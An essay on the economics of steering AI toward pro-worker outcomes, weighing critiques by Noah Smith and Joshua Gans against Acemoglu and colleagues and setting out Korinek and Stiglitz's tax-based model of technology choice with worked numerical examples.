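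Acemoglu and Johnson's best evidence that firms can choose among technologies is that firms in countries with stronger labour institutions made different choices and still competed in world markets. One of their examples is Japan, where car makers combined automation with new tasks. Smith finds this example unconvincing because Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s. But many things affect wages, so the fall does not show that Japanese firms had no choice of technology.

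Smith also argues that nobody can predict what an invention will do to jobs. Experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists rose. He writes that a panel judging technologies before their invention would be throwing darts, and would slow American companies down while Chinese ones went ahead. This is also a serious problem for Atkinson's use of research funds. In October 2026, Acemoglu argued that democratic institutions, not experts alone, should decide the direction of AI, in an exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). But voters who have decided what they want from AI still need to know which project will deliver it.

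Smith's third objection concerns robots. He lists studies from Canada, Spain, Japan and elsewhere in which firms that adopted robots hired more people. He describes Acemoglu and Restrepo's study as one of companies too, but it compares areas, so its result and those of the firm studies can both be true. In a 2020 study of 55,390 French manufacturers, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found that the 598 that adopted robots expanded their workforces, while their competitors cut more jobs than the adopters added. This answers many of the firm-level studies, but not Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann's finding that automation patents raised employment in local labour markets.

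Smith would rather raise the labour share directly, through industry-wide bargaining and wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. A wage subsidy makes it more profitable to develop technology that needs workers, and no official has to judge the technology. The tax reform that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo propose would do the same, so the two sides are closer here than Smith suggests. His objection applies mainly to subsidies for particular technologies.

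Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads it may make it less valuable. Gans points out in *wtf is pro worker ai* that education does the same, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a technology can fail their definition and still be good for society, and they recognise that levelling expertise raises some workers' pay. This makes the definition a poor guide to policy, since a government that followed it strictly could pass over a tool that helps the low-paid at the expense of experts.

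Gans also finds no clear link between the market failures and the nine policies. This criticism is fair for some of them, such as loosening occupational licensing, but less so for tax reform, which addresses a distortion that Acemoglu and his co-authors have measured.

### Is AI automation still so-so?

Gans challenged the idea of so-so AI soon after *Power and Progress* appeared. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he cited gains of up to 50% in programmers' productivity. He added that firms adopt AI only where it is much better than what they had, because reorganising to use it is expensive.

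In July 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work within ten years. In the essay that Huxiu translated, he argued that AI's achievements in programming and radiology were largely confined to the laboratory. He compared AI with dictation software, which was 95% accurate by 1997 but did little for consumers over the next two decades.

Evidence from late 2026 counts against the part about laboratories. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5% when they introduced it in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that public models could complete half of a set of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In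 March 2025 the comparable figure was about one hour. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and neither measure covers work that needs hands or a physical presence.

Whether automation is so-so depends on costs as well as the success rate. Suppose a freelancer charges 100 for a project, an AI attempt costs 5, a person checks the result for 10, and the freelancer redoes failures at full price.

| AI success rate | Paid to people | Paid for AI | Total cost | Saving |
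|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 107.5 | 5 | 112.5 | None |
| 16% | 94 | 5 | 99 | 1 |
| 41% | 69 | 5 | 74 | 26 |

At 2.5% no firm would use the AI. At 16% using it barely pays, and the automation is so-so because people lose 6 in earnings while the saving is only 1. At 41% people lose 31 and the saving is 26, so the automation is no longer so-so. The example also shows that an automation tool need not be nearly flawless if people can check its work cheaply, contrary to what Acemoglu and colleagues assume. Their argument is stronger where mistakes are dangerous or hard to spot, as in aircraft repair, because checking costs far more.

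"So-so" is therefore becoming a poor description of AI in digital work that is easy to check, though it may still fit customer service or medicine. This weakens the argument that automation wastes resources, but not the concern about distribution, because even excellent automation lowers the labour share. The savings from automation create work for people only while people can do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines, a condition that Korinek and Stiglitz examine.

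## Korinek and Stiglitz's model of steering technology

Joseph Stiglitz, Atkinson's co-author in 1969, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, studied how to steer AI. Their paper *Steering Technological Progress* (2020) asks which innovations society should encourage if it wants to raise demand for labour. They circulated drafts in April and August 2020 and in August 2021. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) issued a fuller version in May 2025, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) another in March 2026.

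Korinek and Stiglitz start from the premise that an economy should offer well-paid jobs to everyone able to work. Jobs give people identity, pride and meaning as well as income, and a country may find it politically difficult to sustain the large transfers it would need if AI displaced much of its workforce. In a 2017 working paper, they had found that, under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate the losers from AI without distorting the economy. In the later drafts, they consider what a government can do if it cannot rely on such taxes.

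### What the drafts credit to Atkinson

In drafts of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz write that their model builds on the approach of Atkinson and Stiglitz's textbook *Lectures on Public Economics* (1980). In that approach, a government looks for the best policy given that people and firms will pursue their own interests. If it taxes wages, for example, it must allow for people choosing to work less. Korinek and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to the choice of technology.

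The textbook is the only work by Atkinson in the reference lists of the April 2020, August 2020 and August 2021 drafts, which omit both his 2015 book and his 1969 paper with Stiglitz. On the direction of technological change, the two August drafts cite Kennedy, Samuelson and other theorists of induced innovation, followed by Acemoglu. Stiglitz must have known the 1969 paper, having co-written it, so an omission from these lists is weak evidence about what influenced him. But nothing in the drafts shows that the 2015 book influenced him.

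The 2025 and 2026 versions may credit Atkinson with something more, but neither reference list was available to check. The NBER restricts access to the full text of its version, and the IDEAS catalogue of economics papers lists no references for Korinek and Stiglitz (2026).

Stiglitz acknowledges a larger debt to Atkinson in *Pareto efficient taxation and expenditures*, a 2018 paper dedicated to Atkinson's memory. He says that it develops ideas they had worked on together and that he is "greatly indebted to him". The paper revisits their 1976 theorem that, under certain conditions, a government with the best possible income tax needs no taxes on particular goods. Stiglitz points out that standard models take relative wages as fixed. If policy can change wages, a government may do well to give up some output to raise low-skilled workers' pay, because it then needs to redistribute less. The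 case for steering technology rests on similar reasoning. But the 2018 paper concerns taxation, and its tribute does not by itself show that Stiglitz owed his ideas on AI to Atkinson.

### Choosing technology when transfers are costly

In the model, output is F(ℓ; A), where ℓ is the quantities of labour and capital and A describes the technology. Person *i* owns ℓᵢ of these factors. A planner, an imaginary government that wants the best outcome for society, weights each person's well-being by θᵢ.

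If the planner can move money between people at no cost, she picks the technology that gives the most output, where a further change in A adds nothing (F_A = 0), and then shares out the proceeds. A competitive market also maximises output, though it may distribute the income badly. Transfers can correct the distribution, so there is no reason to steer technology.

Now suppose that she cannot make transfers at all. People then live on what their labour and capital earn, and technology is her only means of changing who gets what. She chooses A so that

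Σ θᵢ × u′ᵢ × (F_ℓA · ℓᵢ) = 0

Here F_ℓA · ℓᵢ is the effect of a small change in technology on person *i*'s earnings, and u′ᵢ is the value of an extra pound to that person, which is higher for the poor than for the rich. The planner weights each person's gain or loss by u′ᵢ and adjusts the technology until the weighted gains and losses cancel out. Economists call this a second-best policy, meaning the best available when a government lacks the ideal instrument.

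Firms left to themselves would still maximise output, so the planner taxes their choice of technology. In the notation of Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), the tax on a unit of A is

τ = −F_ℓA · Cov(u′ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The covariance is positive for a factor owned mostly by poor people, as labour usually is, and negative for one owned mostly by rich people. In the model, the government therefore subsidises technologies that raise wages and taxes those that raise the return on capital. It returns the revenue to the people it came from, so the tax works only by changing firms' choice of technology.

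For example, suppose an innovation lowers workers' income by 3 and raises owners' income by 5. If transfers are costless, owners can pay workers 4, leaving both groups better off by 1. If half of each transfer is lost, owners must pay 6 to cover the workers' loss of 3, which is more than the owners gained. With these numbers, compensation can leave both groups better off only if less than 40% of it is lost.

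Suppose also that firms could develop a tool that assists staff instead of replacing them, and that it would raise each group's income by 0.5. If an extra pound is worth 1.5 to workers and 0.5 to owners, and the planner weights everyone equally, the tax works out as follows.

| | Workers | Owners | Output | Tax | Output less tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that replaces staff | −3 | +5 | +2 | 4 | −2 |
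| Tool that assists staff | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The tax leads firms to choose the tool instead of the machine. Output is 1 lower, but workers avoid a loss of 3.

Most governments can make transfers, but at some cost. The 2025 version allows for this with the condition

F_A = Σ φ′(Tᵢ) × (F_ℓA · ℓᵢ)

where φ′(Tᵢ) is the waste from taxing person *i* by one more pound. If there is no waste, the right-hand side is zero and the planner maximises output again. If taxing owners further would waste a lot, she holds back technologies that mainly enrich owners. Steering is therefore worth more where the social safety net is less efficient, and a country that redistributes cheaply has less reason to interfere with technology.

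Costinot and Werning (2019) reach a more favourable view of innovation because they assume the government can set a flexible tax on labour income and tax the firms that a new technology affects. They find that technological progress is always welcome under these conditions, even though the government cannot compensate everyone perfectly. They also derive formulas for taxing new technologies such as robots, so their result does not rule out intervention. The disagreement is mostly about what governments can do, since a government that can tax the use of a labour-replacing machine well has no need to prevent its invention.

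### Which innovations raise wages

Acemoglu had warned that making workers more productive does not always help them. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, this happens when labour and capital are gross complements, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. The following illustration uses an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed quantities of labour and capital.

| | Output | Wages | Income from capital |
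|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Labour 50% more productive | 240 | 96 | 144 |
| Capital 50% more productive | 240 | 144 | 96 |

An innovation that makes workers more productive and one that improves equipment each raise output by a fifth. But when workers can do more, they need more equipment, so equipment becomes scarce and its owners collect the gain. Better equipment makes workers the scarce factor, so the gain goes to them instead.

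This result conflicts with Atkinson's advice to invest in workers' productivity, which does raise wages in the robot model he used, where machines are perfect substitutes for people. Korinek and Stiglitz's own example supported the same advice in April 2020, when they still assumed that capital and labour were gross substitutes. By August they had switched to gross complements, which they consider more realistic, and the recommendation reversed. To follow the model, a government would need to know the elasticity of substitution, and the right policy could differ between industries.

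Their practical examples do not fit the August result well. In every draft, they present "intelligent assistants" as good for workers, such as augmented-reality devices that guide factory staff through a complicated job, yet these assistants augment labour. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that the benefit to workers depends on the elasticity, and they think ride-hailing may have gone wrong for this reason. The platforms cut the time drivers spent looking for passengers, but this seems to have raised the supply of driving by more than the demand for it.

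In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) explain that a single firm needs fewer workers after such an improvement unless it cuts its price and customers buy enough more in response. They credit the idea of steering to Korinek and Stiglitz and to Acemoglu and Restrepo, and cite nothing by Atkinson.

The augmented-reality device also resembles the hypothetical aircraft-repair tool that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson decline to call pro-worker, because it lets untrained people do the work of mechanics. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that such devices may turn workers into "robots" who merely follow instructions. But their tax formula can be applied to a case that is hard to settle with the definition of pro-worker AI, because it compares the gains of the untrained with the losses of the mechanics and gives more weight to whichever group is poorer. A tool that spreads expertise can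 therefore still deserve a subsidy.

Korinek and Stiglitz also apply the model to automation, using a framework based on work by Zeira and by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Suppose output is highest when machines do half of all tasks, and workers and owners then each receive half the income. A planner who gives workers a weight of 0.7 and owners 0.3, and who values a 1% rise in income equally for everyone, would have machines do about 40% of tasks. Output would be about 2% lower and workers' income about 18% higher. The loss of output is small because output hardly changes near its maximum, but it grows quickly as the planner moves further from that point. The planner could also create new tasks for people instead of limiting automation.

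When the model has several industries, the effect of technological progress depends on what people buy. If demand for a product responds little to its price, more efficient production reduces the demand for workers in that industry. But cheaper food or housing raises poor people's real incomes even if their wages stay the same.

The April 2020 draft gives Waymo's driverless cars as an example of an innovation to avoid. It contrasts them with the directions in Google Maps, which let people with little local knowledge work as drivers. Atkinson also used driverless cars as an example, but Korinek and Stiglitz do not credit him with it in their drafts. This is therefore only a parallel, and a weak one, because driverless cars were an obvious example by then. Atkinson also contrasted them with technology for old people at home, whereas Korinek and Stiglitz compare two ways of getting a passenger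 across town.

### Bargaining power and the rewards of work

So far the market has maximised output and the planner has given some of it up. But when workers have bargaining power, the market can fail to maximise output. A firm can organise production around specialists, who are more productive but hard to replace, or around interchangeable workers. Suppose specialists produce 110 and can insist on 60 in wages, while interchangeable workers produce 100 and earn 45. The firm makes a profit of 50 with specialists and 55 with interchangeable workers, so it chooses the less productive method.

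Korinek and Stiglitz give the conveyor belt and fast-food kitchen procedures as possible examples. In such cases, steering toward specialised work can raise both output and wages. Firms that dominate a local labour market have a similar incentive to give workers training that is useless to other employers.

Atkinson's warehouse company had much the same motive for using robots. Korinek and Stiglitz also say that unions and works councils could steer technology if they had a say in investment, as Atkinson had argued when he proposed a better balance of power. They credit him with neither point in the drafts, but they add a model, which he lacked, of why a profitable technology may be wasteful even by the ordinary standard of output.

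Firms may also neglect how pleasant a job is. In the drafts' model, people supply the same amount of labour whatever the work is like, so firms need not pay more for dull work and gain nothing by making it interesting. The planner also counts people's enjoyment of work. As incomes rise, for example through a basic income for everyone, an extra pound matters less to people and she gives more weight to autonomy, status and companionship at work.

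This resembles Atkinson's wish to keep the human dimension of services, but he was mainly concerned with the person receiving the service, while the 2020 and 2021 drafts focus on the person doing the job. In the 2025 version, technology can also affect people's well-being directly, whether or not they work, which is closer to Atkinson's point. Again, this is a parallel rather than evidence of influence, unless the later text mentions him.

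### When labour loses its value

The 2025 version considers what happens as machines make labour less valuable. One of its applications is a tax on robots that can replace workers perfectly, as in the model Atkinson used. Once firms use such robots, no worker can earn more than a robot costs. If a robot costs 20, the wage is 20, and a tax of 5 on each robot raises the wage to 25 if firms still use some robots. The planner imposes the tax only if she cares enough about workers relative to owners to accept lower output.

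In the general case, Korinek and Stiglitz multiply a group's labour by a number that falls from 1 toward 0 as the labour loses value. At first, this loss of value strengthens the case for steering, because the workers get poorer and transfers to them become larger and more wasteful. But technology also has less effect on their wages as their labour loses value, and none when it is worth nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) conclude that the benefits of steering rise until labour's value falls to a critical threshold, then decline, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

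A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose steering raises wages by a tenth, workers also receive a fixed transfer of 20, and halving someone's income makes an extra pound worth four times as much to them.

| Wage | Gain from steering | Income before steering | Value of an extra pound | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 120 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 23 | 11.5 |
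| 0 | 0 | 20 | 36 | 0 |

The benefit rises as the wage falls from 100 to 20, then shrinks as the wage falls further. In this example, the benefit shrinks only because of the transfer. Without it, workers on very low wages would be close to destitution, and even a tiny rise in pay would be worth more to them the lower their wages fell. The advice to shift toward redistribution is therefore useful only if the government can redistribute, and Korinek and Stiglitz began by doubting that countries could sustain large transfers.

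Korinek responds to this difficulty in *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article for general readers. He thinks steering technology now would give society time to build the institutions that people will need later. These institutions could include a basic income that grows with capital income, or public stakes in AI companies. Atkinson had also proposed public stakes in companies, but Korinek does not mention him in the article.

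Korinek and Stiglitz's formulas show why there is a threshold but not when an economy will reach it. Groups of workers could also reach it at different times, since one group's labour can lose its value while another's remains scarce. A government might then need to steer technology in favour of nurses while supporting translators with transfers.

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that, beyond the threshold, steering should aim increasingly at human well-being instead of the productivity of labour. People who dislike their work stop once the wage falls low enough, but in the 2025 version those who enjoy it continue even without pay. Technology can still make their work, and everyone's life outside work, better or worse.

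### Acting without knowing the effects

Applying any of these formulas requires knowing what an innovation will do to wages. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that progress is "a step into the unknown", and that their policies will be harder to apply the more fundamental an innovation is. They answer that we have some idea who will gain and who will lose from a good deal of innovation. Innovators might be able to tell when policy-makers cannot.

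Klinova and Korinek try to make such forecasts practical with seven questions for AI developers, including which workers lose their jobs, who gets the new ones, and what happens at suppliers and competitors. For customer-service chatbots, they expect agents in the United States, India and the Philippines to lose work, while a smaller number of jobs go to engineers and other graduates. They are less pessimistic about driverless grocery delivery, because shops would need more people to pack orders. The answers indicate the direction of change but not its precise size, and the questions are hardest to answer for basic research, which can lead to many different products.

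Klinova and Korinek argue that uncertainty does not excuse developers from thinking about the effects, just as gaps in climate science do not excuse recklessness about emissions. This is a fair argument for trying to forecast the effects, but it does not address Noah Smith's objection that such forecasts often fail.

From August 2020, Korinek and Stiglitz add a more promising suggestion, that governments could commit in advance to taxes or subsidies but set them only after an innovation's effects were clear. An inventor who saw an even chance of a later tax of 4 would treat it as an expected cost of 2, and might choose another design. Officials would not have to predict these effects, but they would still have to separate the innovation's effect on wages from other changes since its introduction. Inventors would also have to believe that a future government would keep the promise.
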